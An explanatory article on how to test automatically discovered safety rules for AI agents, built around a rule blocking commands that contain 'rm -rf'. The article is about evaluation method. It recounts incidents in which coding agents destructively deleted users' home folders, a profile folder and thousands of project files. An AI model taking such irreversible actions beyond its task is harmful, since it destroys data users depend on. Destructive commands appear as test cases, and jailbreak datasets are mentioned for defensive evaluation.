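# How to test an automatically discovered safety rule: disconfirming cases, near-miss controls and held-out splits

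## What a discovered safety rule is and how it can be wrong

A safety rule for an AI system states which inputs the system should refuse or which actions it should not carry out. Such rules matter most for agents, which are programs in which a language model picks actions, such as running a command, sending a payment or pouring a liquid, and other software executes them. Engineers have mostly written these rules by hand, but programs and language models now also propose them by generalising from recorded failures. A rule proposed this way is a *candidate rule* until someone accepts it for use.

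Whatever its origin, a rule has to sort every case it meets into unsafe or safe. That makes it a classifier, usually one with three parts. The trigger is the event that makes the software consult the rule. The condition is what must hold for the rule to flag the event. Exceptions exempt cases that would otherwise meet the condition. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing such rules. One of their examples has a money transfer as its trigger and "the recipient is not a family member" as its condition; when both hold, the agent must ask the user before it proceeds. In general form, a rule flags a case x when

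trigger(x) AND condition(x) AND NOT exception(x).

The *target category* is the set of cases that are actually unsafe under the policy or harm in question, whether or not the rule flags them. A rule is right to the extent that the cases it flags match the target category. Usually nobody can write out the target category in full, but people can judge whether a given case belongs to it if they have settled the policy first. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that adjusts medication doses may be unsafe in a hospital but acceptable in a research laboratory, so a rule that flags it can be right under the hospital's policy and wrong under the laboratory's.

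### The example rule: block any command containing `rm -rf`

On Unix-like systems, `rm` deletes files. The option `-r` also deletes everything inside a folder, and `-f` skips confirmation prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of a user's Mac by running `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` (Willison, 2025). The first three items look like ordinary project folders, but `~/` means the user's entire home folder. In August 2026, a developer asked an agent for a backup, and the agent mistook the developer's profile folder for a misplaced temporary copy and ran `rm -rf` on it (Tom's Hardware, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*).

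A person or program generalising from these two reports could easily arrive at the rule *block any command containing `rm -rf`*. Its trigger is that the agent is about to run a shell command, its condition is that the command contains `rm -rf`, and it has no exceptions. The target category, however, is actions that permanently delete data the user wants to keep.

### Where candidate rules come from

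One way to discover safety rules is to edit symbolic rules using labelled records of agent actions. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules written by experts and logs that people have marked safe or unsafe. Its program finds the logs that the rules misclassify, looks for the few yes/no tests that separate missed dangers from false alarms, and adds a condition, an exception or a new branch to the rules. *World2Rules* (2026) applies related logic-learning methods to aviation, using records of both normal operation and safety violations.

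A language model can instead condense failure reports into plain-language conditional instructions. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) reduced 461 findings from failed coding sessions to 15 such rules. One of them, in simplified form, forbids the agent from changing a failing test to make it pass, unless the task is to correct the test. The rules go into the agent's prompt, so the agent's own model, not a separate program, determines whether a rule applies.

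Discovery can also start from a model's behaviour, without any incident reports. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat a behaviour pattern as a statistical hypothesis and test it with fresh queries. For instance, the hypothesis might be that a model asked to summarise a famous novel exceeds 100 words more than 20% of the time. They distinguish failure cases, which are single instances, from failure modes, which predict outputs from inputs. A safety rule has to describe a failure mode.

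### Four outcomes and three rates

A rule can flag a case as unsafe or let it through, and the case can actually be unsafe or safe, which gives four possible outcomes. "Positive" means that the rule flagged the case.

| | Case is in the target category (unsafe) | Case is outside it (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule flags the case | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Rule lets the case through | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

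A *false positive* is thus a safe case that the rule flags, and a *false negative* is an unsafe case that the rule lets through. Three rates summarise the counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that really are unsafe.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of unsafe cases that the rule flags.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe cases that the rule flags.

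Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, of which 20 would destroy data the user wants, and the rule blocks 15 of those 20 along with 60 of the 980 safe ones. Recall is 15/20, or 75%. The false positive rate is 60/980, about 6%. Precision is 15/75, or 20%. If the same rule errs at the same rates on a test set of 20 unsafe and 20 safe commands, it will block 15 unsafe commands and on average 1.2 safe ones, and its precision will be about 93%. Precision rises only because the mix of cases has changed. Recall is calculated from the unsafe cases alone and the false positive rate from the safe cases alone, so the proportion of unsafe cases does not affect them, and they carry over better from a test to live use. They still depend on which unsafe and safe cases the testers chose.

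Improving precision often worsens recall, and vice versa. In its machine-learning course, Google advises prioritizing recall when false negatives do more harm than false positives. That seems the right starting point for irreversible deletion, where a false negative can lead to the loss of a home folder, while a false positive interrupts the user. But a user whose agent stalls fifty times a day may well switch the rule off.

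### Too narrow, too broad, or both

A rule is too narrow when it misses cases in the target category (false negatives) and too broad when it flags cases outside that category (false positives). A rule can be both at once, since the set of cases it flags can overlap with the target category without either containing the other.

Rules written by experts can flag safe behavior or miss unsafe behavior. Ma and colleagues scored two existing rule sets before their program had edited either. The set for code-running agents caught 37 of 38 unsafe records but also flagged 31 safe ones. The set for household robots raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe records. Rules written by language models have the same problems. *AIR* (2026), which had OpenAI's GPT-5 write rules for several kinds of agent, found some of the rules too closely tailored to particular examples and others too abstract.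 In a study of automated driving, *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) found that some models made rules overly conservative when revising them and risked fitting them only to the data at hand.

The example rule errs both ways, and a handful of cases is enough to show it.

| Case | Unsafe? | Rule's output | Outcome | Kind of test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
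| `rm -rf ~/` (deletes the home folder) | Yes | Block | True positive | Confirming case |
| `rm -rf build/cache` (clears files that the next build recreates) | No | Block | False positive | Near-miss control |
| `echo "rm -rf"` (prints the characters) | No | Block | False positive | Near-miss control |
| `shutil.rmtree(Path.home())` (deletes the home folder from Python) | Yes | Allow | False negative | Paraphrased unsafe case |

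A *confirming case* is a test case that resembles the cases the rule was derived from and that the rule should classify correctly. For example, the incidents involved deleting a home folder with `rm -rf`, and the rule blocks this.

A *near-miss control* is a safe case that shares the surface features of unsafe ones but lacks the feature that makes them unsafe. Clearing a build cache uses the same program and options as the disasters did, but nobody wants to keep the files it deletes. Printing the text of the command is also a near miss, because it deletes nothing. Wang and colleagues drew their robot tests from a collection that pairs "fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop" with the same task aimed at a houseplant. A rule against pouring water would wrongly forbid the second task.

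A *paraphrased unsafe case* has the same harm as a known unsafe one, but different wording or a different route. For example, Python's `shutil.rmtree` function deletes a folder and everything in it without using the characters `rm -rf`. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports a loss by such a route in September 2026, when a clean-up script that Claude Code had written for itself deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. The script was in Python, according to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech news report. It had a safeguard against following symbolic links out of the old test copy, but the copy contained Windows junctions, another kind of folder link, and the script followed them into the live project.

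Near-miss controls and paraphrased unsafe cases are both *disconfirming cases*, which are test cases chosen because the rule will misclassify them if it has a particular, named flaw. The build cache case tests whether the rule ignores what the command deletes, and the `shutil.rmtree` case tests whether it recognises only one way of deleting.

Small changes in a rule's wording can change which commands it gets wrong. Claude Code lets users write deny rules such as `Bash(rm *)`, which applies to commands that begin with `rm`. This rule would correctly allow `echo "rm -rf"`, which only prints text. It would also wrongly allow `xargs -n1 rm -rf`, which passes a list of files to `rm` one at a time, because the command begins with `xargs`. A rule against any command containing `rm -rf` would block both. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a deny rule covers the form of command the agent usually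 produces and is not a security boundary around the program.

Repairing a rule can introduce new errors. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a deletion rule first gains an exception for temporary files, to stop false alarms, and then a second branch that flags any use of `shutil.rmtree`, to catch deletions the rule had missed. Both edits fix real mistakes, but the new branch has no exception for temporary files, so the rule now flags a Python script that clears a scratch folder. The exception is also risky if the test for "temporary" relies on the agent's own description of what it is deleting. In the August 2026 incident, the agent mistook the profile folder for a temporary backup. Editing the rule's condition also can't fix a trigger that is too narrow. If the trigger covers only shell commands and the agent has a separate tool for running Python, the software never checks the rule when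 the agent uses that tool. Ma and colleagues keep triggers fixed while their program edits rules, reasoning that in their domains the guarded tool determines the trigger.

### How the task differs from falsification in control engineering

Engineers who work on cars, aircraft and other software-controlled machines use the word "falsification" for a related task. They write down a requirement, take it as given, and search for an input that makes the machine violate it. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. A number called robustness measures the margin by which a run complies. Here it is 120 minus the highest speed in those 20 seconds, and the search tries to bring it below zero. With full throttle early on and none afterwards, the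 car peaks at 119.6 in that period and complies. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 at the twentieth second, which is a counterexample and counts against the car.

In the first of those runs, the car does exceed 120 shortly after the window closes, but the search doesn't report this because the requirement stops at 20 seconds. The search takes the requirement as given, so it doesn't test whether 20 seconds was the right window or 120 the right limit. Testing a discovered safety rule means checking whether the rule itself is right, so a counterexample is a case where the rule's output and the target category disagree.

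Proofs about software have the same weakness. A verifier can prove that a program meets its specification on every possible input, but, as *claimcheck* (2026) notes, it has no access to the plain-language requirement behind the specification. In the paper's example of a sorting program, if the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that throws away half the list passes.

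In falsification, the requirement is a formula that scores each simulated run, so a computer can score thousands of runs without human help. But a candidate rule is itself being tested, so the tester has to score it against an *answer key*, a set of correct safe or unsafe labels. These labels must come from a source other than the rule, because the rule would always match labels it had produced.

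The cases also have to be independent. A *held-out split* is a set of cases that the testers put aside before discovery and that nobody uses to propose or revise the rule. To keep this set independent, testers have to track each *case family*, which is all the test cases derived from one original scenario, template or source. Fifty copies of the December 2025 command, each with a different folder name, are one family and provide much less information than fifty unrelated incidents.

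The value of a passed test depends on its *severity*, the probability that the test would have exposed a given flaw if the flaw were present. The same test can be severe for one flaw and not for another. If we suspect that the example rule misses deletions from Python, testing it on a thousand commands containing `rm -rf` has a severity of zero, while testing it on a single well-made `shutil.rmtree` case has a high severity.

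When a program proposes many rules or patterns, some of those it reports may also be false. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of accepted findings that are false. Some textbooks use the same name for 1 minus precision, which is a share of flagged cases rather than findings. Madras and colleagues measured the false discovery rate for several language-model discovery methods that did not statistically control it and found values between 0.4 and 0.95.

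## Why passing confirming cases does not validate a rule

Confirming cases for the rule *block any command containing `rm -rf`* are easy to produce. A tester can take the command that deleted a user's home folder and change the folder names to make forty versions, and the rule will block them all. It would still do so if it missed every deletion done from Python and blocked every harmless clean-up, so the forty passes don't show that it lacks either fault. A psychologist showed in 1960, using sets of three numbers, that people easily fall into this way of testing.

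### The 2-4-6 experiment

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Each student wrote down further sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said after each set whether it fitted. He told students to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. They could continue after a wrong announcement, and a session could last up to 45 minutes.

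Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule on their first attempt. Another 22 began with a wrong one, most often "increasing in intervals of two", and one never announced a rule. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) report that 21 students eventually announced the correct rule, and they found the same habit of testing in language models.

One first-year student in Wason's experiment tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5. All four sets fitted his rule, and she announced that each number is the previous one plus two. The rule was only that the numbers increase, so Wason would have said yes to every set that went up by two. She found the correct rule at her fifth announcement.

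For each reason a student gave for a set of numbers, Wason counted how many sets, from that one onward, fitted the reason and how many did not. The ratio of sets that did not fit to sets that did averaged 1.79 for the six students whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose first was wrong. The successful students also tried more sets before announcing a rule, 8.0 on average against 3.7. Wason didn't assign students to a way of testing, so these figures can't prove that the testing caused the success. Because he also designed the task so that the obvious guesses would all be too narrow, it shows how confirming tests can mislead but not how often they do so elsewhere.

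Adding cases that get the answer "no" does not by itself solve the problem. A student who thinks the rule is "steps of two upwards" and tries 6 4 2 learns that it does not fit, but the student's rule already excluded it. Only a set that breaks the student's rule but fits the true one, such as 1 17 23, can show that the student is wrong. A safety tester who adds a few plainly harmless commands like `ls`, which lists files, has the same problem, because the keyword rule allows `ls` and so would any sensible rule.

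After announcing a wrong rule, three students announced the same rule again in different words. Language models rephrase easily, so a tester should expect them to do this too. Two rules that flag the same cases are the same rule, however they are worded, so the reworded rule fails wherever the old one did.

### Which test can refute which rule

The value of testing cases that a hypothesis excludes depends on how the hypothesis is wrong. Klayman and Ha (1987) made this point in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, correcting many readers who had concluded from Wason that people should test such cases.

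Let H be the set of cases that a candidate rule flags, and T the set of cases that really are unsafe. In what Klayman and Ha call a positive test, the tester picks a case in H and checks whether it is in T. In a negative test, the tester picks the case from outside H. H and T can be related in five ways, and the relation determines which of the two tests can refute the rule.

| Relation | A deletion rule of this kind | Can a case the rule flags refute it? | Can a case the rule lets through refute it? |
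|---|---|---|---|
| H lies inside T (too narrow) | Block any action that deletes the whole home folder | No, every flagged case is unsafe | Yes, if the case is unsafe |
| H and T overlap (too narrow and too broad) | Block any command containing `rm -rf` | Yes, if the case is safe | Yes, if the case is unsafe |
| H surrounds T (too broad) | Block any action that deletes or overwrites stored data | Yes, if the case is safe | No, every case it lets through is safe |
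| H and T share nothing | Block only the deletion of files that the next build recreates | Yes, every flagged case does | Yes, if the case is unsafe |
| H and T coincide (correct) | Block any action that permanently deletes data the user wants to keep | No | No |

Only unsafe cases that the rule misses can refute a too-narrow rule, and only safe cases that it flags can refute a too-broad one. Wason's students were mostly in the first row, where positive tests never fail. The example rule is in the second, so both kinds of counterexample exist. A tester does not know which row a new rule is in and therefore has to look for both kinds. The fourth row is unlikely for a rule drawn from a real incident, because the rule will normally flag at least that incident. In the last row every test passes, but positive tests alone give the same result in the first row. Checking every possible case would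 show which row the rule is in, but the possible commands are endless.

A positive test, in Klayman and Ha's sense, can refute a rule, so it is different from a confirming case. `rm -rf build/cache` is a positive test of the example rule because the rule flags it, but it is also a near-miss control that refutes the rule. `ls` is a negative test, and it has no chance of refuting the rule. Klayman and Ha separate two meanings of "seeking disconfirmation": testing cases that the hypothesis excludes, and testing cases that are likely to prove it wrong. The second meaning is the one that matters in a safety test.

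They also argue that positive testing is often a good habit. When the target T is rare and the hypothesis H picks out roughly the right number of cases, H is far more likely to be wrong about a case it picks out than about one it leaves out. If H and T each make up a share p of all cases, the chance of an error is (1 − p)/p times as high, which is 49 times at p = 2%.

Of the 1,000 commands in the earlier calculation, 20 were unsafe. The rule blocked 15 of the unsafe commands and 60 of the 980 safe ones.

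| The tester picks at random | The rule is refuted if the command is | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A command the rule blocks | Safe | 60/75 = 80% |
| A command already known to be safe | Blocked | 60/980 = 6% |
| A command already known to be unsafe | Allowed | 5/20 = 25% |
| A command the rule allows | Unsafe | 5/925 = 0.5% |

It is more efficient to look for false positives by having people judge the commands the rule blocks, and for false negatives by checking whether the rule catches actions already known to be harmful. A reviewer reading through allowed commands would have to read 185 on average to find each dangerous one. Klayman and Ha reach the same ordering for rare targets in general.

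All of these chances assume that cases are picked at random, but testers copy confirming cases from the unsafe incidents that produced the rule. Among these copies, the 80% in the first line drops to zero because every copy is unsafe, and the 25% in the third line drops to zero because the rule blocks every copy. So Klayman and Ha's defence of positive testing does not extend to confirming cases.

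The scores that rule-learning programs report can also fail to count the cases a rule misses. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) explain in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* that these programs usually attach a confidence score to each rule. In their example, "if the veil is white and the odour is foul, the mushroom is poisonous" has a confidence of 90%. Confidence is the same measure as precision, so it excludes poisonous mushrooms that do not match the description. A rule can therefore have perfect confidence and still miss nearly all poisonous mushrooms.

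### Refutation, weight of evidence and severity

Philosophers have long disputed whether passed tests support a hypothesis at all. Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* starts from the point that no set of particular observations implies a universal statement, but a single observation can contradict one. Suppose a rule says that every command that destroys wanted data contains `rm -rf`. A thousand destructive commands that contain `rm -rf` do not prove the rule, but one call to `shutil.rmtree` on a home folder disproves it.

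Popper concedes that people can always dodge a refutation by adding an assumption or changing a definition. Someone who sees the Python case might reply that the rule only ever covered shell commands. That narrower rule may be sensible, but it is a different rule, and it leaves home folders exposed to Python. Popper's answer is a method that forbids investigators to dodge refutations this way.

Popper (1962), in *Science*, the first chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, citing his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the experience was now presumably a thousand-and-one-fold. He objected that Adler could have explained any case, so each explained case showed only that Adler could explain it. Einstein's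 theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that starlight would bend near the sun by an amount that astronomers could check during an eclipse, and the theory would have failed had they found no bending. Popper concluded that confirmations count only when they result from predictions that could have failed. He added that investigators must agree beforehand on which observations would refute the theory.

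The same criticism applies to plain-language safety rules. "Avoid risky deletions" seems harder to fault than a keyword rule only because whoever applies it can decide afterwards which deletions were risky. Unless someone specifies before testing how the rule classifies each case, no case can count against it.

Popper's logic leaves out degrees. van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, argue for the Bayesian alternative, in which evidence raises or lowers the odds between hypotheses:

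odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A pass can therefore be strong or weak evidence for a rule, depending on the rival hypothesis. One white swan decisively favors "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but only slightly favors it over "fewer than 80% of swans are white". A pass is also stronger evidence when the prediction was risky. van Dongen and colleagues borrow an example in which one forecaster predicts rain in Turin on three days next month and another names the three days. Out of about a billion possible patterns of wet and dry days, 4,060 fit the first forecast and one fits the second, so being right is much stronger evidence for the second forecaster.

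Klayman and Ha had already worked out how far a test should be expected to move a tester's belief. Let P be the current probability that the rule is the best one available, z the chance that the test goes against it, and e the chance that the test would go against even the best possible rule. The expected change in P, whichever way it moves, is

2 × (z − e) × P.

Suppose a rule has a 50% chance of being valid, a test case has a 30% chance of failing, and a valid rule would never fail it. A failure would lower the probability that the rule is valid by 50 points, and a pass would raise it by about 21. Weighted by their chances, each outcome contributes 15 points to the expected change of 30. Passes therefore contribute as much as failures on average, provided that failure was a real possibility. A confirming case of the keyword rule has no chance of failing, so the expected change is zero.

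The third position comes from Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she sets a minimum requirement for evidence. Data that agree with a claim are no evidence for it if the method was practically certain to produce agreement and had little chance of finding a flaw. She calls this "bad evidence, no test". In *Severe Testing* (2025), she gives the fuller requirement that the claim must agree with the data and would very probably have done worse if it were false.

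In an example of Mayo's that van Dongen and colleagues retell, engineers take 100 temperature readings of the water leaving a damaged cooling plant and get an average of 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true average is above 150 passes with a severity of about 98%, because a true average of 150 or less would nearly always have produced a lower measured average. The claim that it is above 153, the level of a full emergency, has a severity of only 16%. Similarly, forty blocked `rm -rf` commands are good evidence that the rule recognises `rm -rf` but very poor evidence that it recognises destructive deletion.

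Mayo's book describes how a severe test became an empty one. Between 2007 and 2010, more than 100 patients signed up for trials at Duke University that used a prediction model to match cancer treatments to tumours. The researchers were supposed to check the model on samples that had not been used to build it. A student later reported that they had removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best, which in effect turned the test set into a collection of confirming cases. When two outside researchers, Baggerly and Coombes, kept the samples used to build the model separate from those used to test it, the predictions were no better than chance.

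Mayo and the Bayesians still disagree, partly about whether the way a rule was found affects the evidence for it. Suppose a program tries 10,000 candidate rules on a set of logs and reports the one that fits best. A likelihood ratio computed from those logs is the same as if an engineer had written that single rule in advance. Mayo objects that such a large search will probably turn up a well-fitting rule even if all 10,000 are wrong, and that a theory of evidence should reflect this. van Dongen and colleagues accept that the ratio ignores how the test came about, and use severity earlier, to choose tests with a high expected yield. They also object that Mayo's severity is hard to determine until the alternatives are specified. Mayo's objection seems more pressing for a program that searches through many rules. A Bayesian could allow for the search by giving each of the 10,000 rules a low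 starting probability, and both sides would benefit from fresh cases.

Under all three accounts, the forty passes do not validate the rule. Popper would say that the rule took no risk. For van Dongen and colleagues, the passes are equally likely under this rule and a better one, so the likelihood ratio is 1. For Mayo, the test could not have exposed the flaw.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, applies severe testing to one flaw, that an algorithm predicts something other than what its developers intend. An admissions algorithm, for instance, may predict applicants' gender. Testers name one or more acceptable outcomes, such as later grades, and one unacceptable outcome, such as gender. They adjust the algorithm's scores to each outcome and compare the prediction errors. The algorithm passes only if the data show that it predicts every acceptable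 outcome better than the unacceptable one. Testers presume the flaw until the data show otherwise, so a flawed algorithm will rarely pass. In Coston's admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race. Coston treats a failure to pass as inconclusive, since a sound algorithm can also fail when there are too few data.

The idea applies to the example rule if "the command contains `rm -rf`" is the unacceptable outcome and "the command destroys wanted data" is the acceptable one. The keyword rule would not pass on a varied test set, because it predicts the presence of `rm -rf` perfectly but the destruction of wanted data only partly. On a test set of only confirming cases, the two outcomes are identical in every case, so no rule could pass, however good.

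### Forty confirming cases against five near misses

When a language model applies a deletion rule written in plain language, testers want to know whether it is working out what each command would delete, as the correct rule requires, or only reacting to the characters `rm -rf`.

They begin with 40 confirming cases, and the model blocks all 40. Under the correct rule each block has a probability of 1, and under the keyword rule it also has a probability of 1. The likelihood ratio is

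(1/1)⁴⁰ = 1.

Whatever odds the testers gave before, they should give the same odds now. Four thousand cases would leave them in the same place.

Next they try near-miss controls. Say that a model following the correct rule handles one of these properly with probability 0.95, since it will sometimes misjudge whether the user wants the files. A model following the keyword rule manages it with probability 0.40, because some of the harmless commands clear a folder without using the exact characters `rm -rf`, and the keyword rule lets those through. (Both figures are invented for the illustration.) One success gives a ratio of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. Five successes give

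(0.95/0.40)⁵ ≈ 76.

Testers who started at even odds should now put the probability of the correct rule at about 99%. Sceptics who started at 10 to 1 against it should put it at about 88%. A failure lowers the odds sharply because its likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.60, or 1 to 12. Four successes and one failure therefore give a combined ratio of only about 2.7.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the five results are independent once we know which rule the model is following. If all five commands are `rm -rf build/cache` with the folder renamed, they belong to one case family, and a model that gets the first right will get the rest right too. In the extreme case, the five successes count as one, and the ratio is 2.4 instead of 76. Five near misses from unrelated projects, with different commands and different reasons for being harmless, are much closer to independent.

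The 76 to 1 ratio also holds only against the keyword rule, which is Mayo's second complaint about likelihood ratios. A hypothesis can beat the rival it was compared with and still be badly wrong. Suppose the model follows the keyword rule with an exception for any path containing "build", "cache" or "tmp". If the five near misses all involve such paths, this rule does as well on them as the correct one, and the ratio between the two is about 1. Yet the model would allow `rm -rf ~/house-build-photos`. Testers need a case aimed at each flaw they suspect, and flaws that nobody has thought of remain untested.

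### What confirming cases are good for

Confirming cases are still useful. Near misses are all safe, so a rule that never blocks anything handles every one correctly. Such a rule would produce the five successes above with probability 1, compared with 0.77 for the correct rule. A single confirming case rules it out, because it would allow the home folder to be deleted.

Real rules can fail on the cases they were written to catch because of simple mistakes. A pattern may contain a typo, or a new exception may cover the incident that prompted the rule. Repairs can introduce such mistakes, so it makes sense to rerun the confirming cases after every edit.

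A few confirming cases are usually enough to rule out a broken rule. If a fault stops the rule from working at all, the first case exposes it. If the fault affects half of the ways people write the command, for example because the rule fails when a folder name is in quotation marks, ten independent passes favour a working rule over the faulty one by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. After that, more cases of the same sort add little. These passes are evidence against a broken rule because it would have failed some of them, but they are no evidence against the keyword rule, which would have passed them all.

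### When the rule claims a rate

Popper's asymmetry between confirmation and refutation holds exactly for universal statements, but few safety rules are meant to be universal. A team may only expect its rule to catch most destructive deletions, so one miss would be a poor reason to discard it. Klayman and Ha agree that when some error is unavoidable, a counterexample counts against a hypothesis but isn't conclusive. Even the best available rule will get some cases wrong, and some of its apparent mistakes will be labeling errors in the test cases.

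The test has to measure the rate that the team claims. Suppose the team claims that its rule catches at least 95% of destructive deletions. In 100 independent unsafe cases, a rule with exactly that recall would miss five on average and would catch all 100 less than 1% of the time. One miss is therefore consistent with the claim. Twelve misses would be strong evidence against it, since a rule with 95% recall would miss twelve or more only about once in 230 such tests. Confidence bounds determine how many cases a team needs before it can rely on such a figure. But no number of confirming cases can establish the rate, because it is a share of some population, here the destructive deletions that the agent will actually attempt, and copies of one incident are not a sample of that population.

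The team also has to state the rate and the population before the test. If it claims that its rule catches every destructive deletion, and says it meant 95% only after a Python script gets through, it is changing the claim to avoid refutation, which Popper wanted to forbid.

A single counterexample may refute a narrower claim even when it doesn't refute the claimed overall rate. The keyword rule looks for the characters `rm -rf`, so it misses every Python deletion that avoids them. If Python accounts for 3% of destructive deletions in the logs, a rule that catches everything else still has 97% recall and will pass a test of the overall rate. But that 3% was measured while the agent was free to use `rm -rf`. Once the rule blocks that command, an agent still trying to delete the folder may turn to Python, which would increase the share of deletions the rule misses.

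## Splitting the cases before discovery begins

To measure how many destructive deletions a rule catches, testers need cases that played no part in producing the rule. If the discovery program has already read the whole incident log, setting some cases aside afterwards doesn't help, because the rule already reflects them. Testers therefore have to split the cases into three parts before discovery begins.

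| Part | What testers may use it for | What they may not use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery cases | Proposing candidate rules | Showing that a rule works |
| Development cases | Finding a rule's mistakes, revising it, choosing between versions | Showing that the finished rule works |
| Final cases | Scoring one finished rule, once | Proposing, revising or choosing rules |

Only the final cases are a held-out split. Testers can run a rule on the development cases as often as they like, but each revision is meant to fix mistakes found there, so the score on those cases rises partly because the rule has been fitted to them.

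A discovery program that keeps notes between runs can unintentionally leak information from the final cases into later runs. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) describes a research system built to prevent this. The system stores held-out examples, responses and scores in a separate record that the agents don't use for their memory or later research decisions.

A log with only two incidents, like the one behind the example rule, is too small to split. Both incidents go to discovery, and the testers have to collect cases for the other two parts from elsewhere.

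### What to keep together

Testers can split the data by individual case or by larger unit, keeping all the cases in each unit in the same part. The unit they choose determines what a good final score means.

| Unit kept whole | In the deletion example | What a good final score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Single case | Each command goes to a part at random | The rule handles more versions of incidents it was drawn from |
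| Case family | All versions of one incident stay together | The rule handles new incidents of the same general kind |
| Task | All cases in which the agent was making a backup stay together | The rule works when the agent is doing a different job |
| Source dataset | All cases from one company's logs stay together | The rule works on cases that somebody else collected |
| Harm type | All cases of overwritten databases stay together | The rule extends to a kind of harm it was not drawn from |
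| Time period | Everything after August 2026 is a final case | The rule keeps working on later incidents |

A case family includes the safe cases that testers build from an incident. If `rm -rf ~/` is a discovery case, a near-miss control made by changing its target belongs in discovery too.

Splitting case by case is rarely right, because related cases can end up in different parts. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares models that judge whether a response is harmful, using answers from 16 language models to each question. A classifier could learn from one model's answer that a question tends to produce harm, then score well on another model's answer to the same question while barely using that answer's text. The study therefore kept all rows with the same question together, while balancing harmful and safe answers across the parts. *DriftNet* (2026), which detects hijacked agents from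 records of their steps, keeps each task template in one part, because a detector could otherwise score well by recognising the task.

Cases can need splitting by two units at once. *The Model's Tell* (2026) tests a detector of attacks that try to extract confidential text. Its held-out sets pair new content with familiar attacks, familiar content with new attacks, and new content with new attacks. If the score drops only when the attacks are new, testers know that the detector has trouble generalizing to new attacks rather than new content. A set of cases can also vary in one respect but not another. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that the prompts in one released attack set all made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters added to it. The study built a replacement with 850 different requests, but they all use the same method of attack, so a good score on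 them supports a claim about new requests but not about new attacks.

Sometimes the units overlap so much that testers cannot separate them all. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) audits an agent that translates database code and learns from past translations. In the original split, 72% of the test items had the same correct answer as some training item. Grouping by both answer and documentation topic would have put 96% of all items in one block, so the audit grouped by answer alone. In the new split, no answer appeared in both training and test, but 88 of the 113 test topics also appeared in training. The new split can therefore support a claim that the agent handles new answers, but it provides little support for a claim about new topics.

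Holding out a harm type is useful only if the rule is meant to cover it. A rule about deletion doesn't fail because it misses leaked passwords. A split by time is the closest to how the rule will be used. For the keyword rule, a time split would have put the September loss from a Python script among the final cases, and the rule would probably have missed it.

Each case must stay in the same part of the split as new incidents arrive. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) assigns each unit to a part using a stable hash, a fixed number computed from something like the unit's name. Reshuffling the list after it has grown can silently move old cases, even with the same random seed.

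### How a random split leaks

If testers randomly assign 60% of cases to discovery and 20% to each of the other two parts, each sibling of a final case has a 60% chance of being a discovery case. In a family of three, the chance that at least one of the two siblings is a discovery case is therefore 1 − 0.4², or 84%. In a family of 25, it is practically certain.

When versions of the same incident appear in both the discovery part and the final part, a bad rule can pass the test. For example, a program that has seen several versions of the August 2026 incident might propose *block any deletion of a folder called "profile"*. That rule would also catch the versions in the final part, but it would miss nearly every other destructive deletion.

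*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), a study of software that sorts purchases into categories, compared a random split with one that kept identical items on the same side. For learned models that used the words themselves, the random split overstated accuracy in all 24 comparisons, by amounts ranging from 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points. The full effect of leakage is probably larger, because near-duplicates still appeared on both sides of the better split.

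Testers can look for leaks by searching for near-duplicates across the parts. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) checked its random split of jailbreak prompts, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, by comparing a fingerprint of each full text. Changing one folder name changes the fingerprint, so this check misses near-duplicates. The study also ran a split with entirely separate sources. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used a looser check in a collection ordered by date. It matched the first 150 characters of prompts from two sources and removed 18 that would otherwise have appeared at the wrong time. Neither check would match `rm -rf ~/` with `shutil.rmtree(Path.home())`, which both delete the home directory but share almost no characters. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, can catch rewordings, though someone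 has to read the closest pairs and decide which are the same scenario. The most reliable protection is to record which scenario each case came from when writing it.

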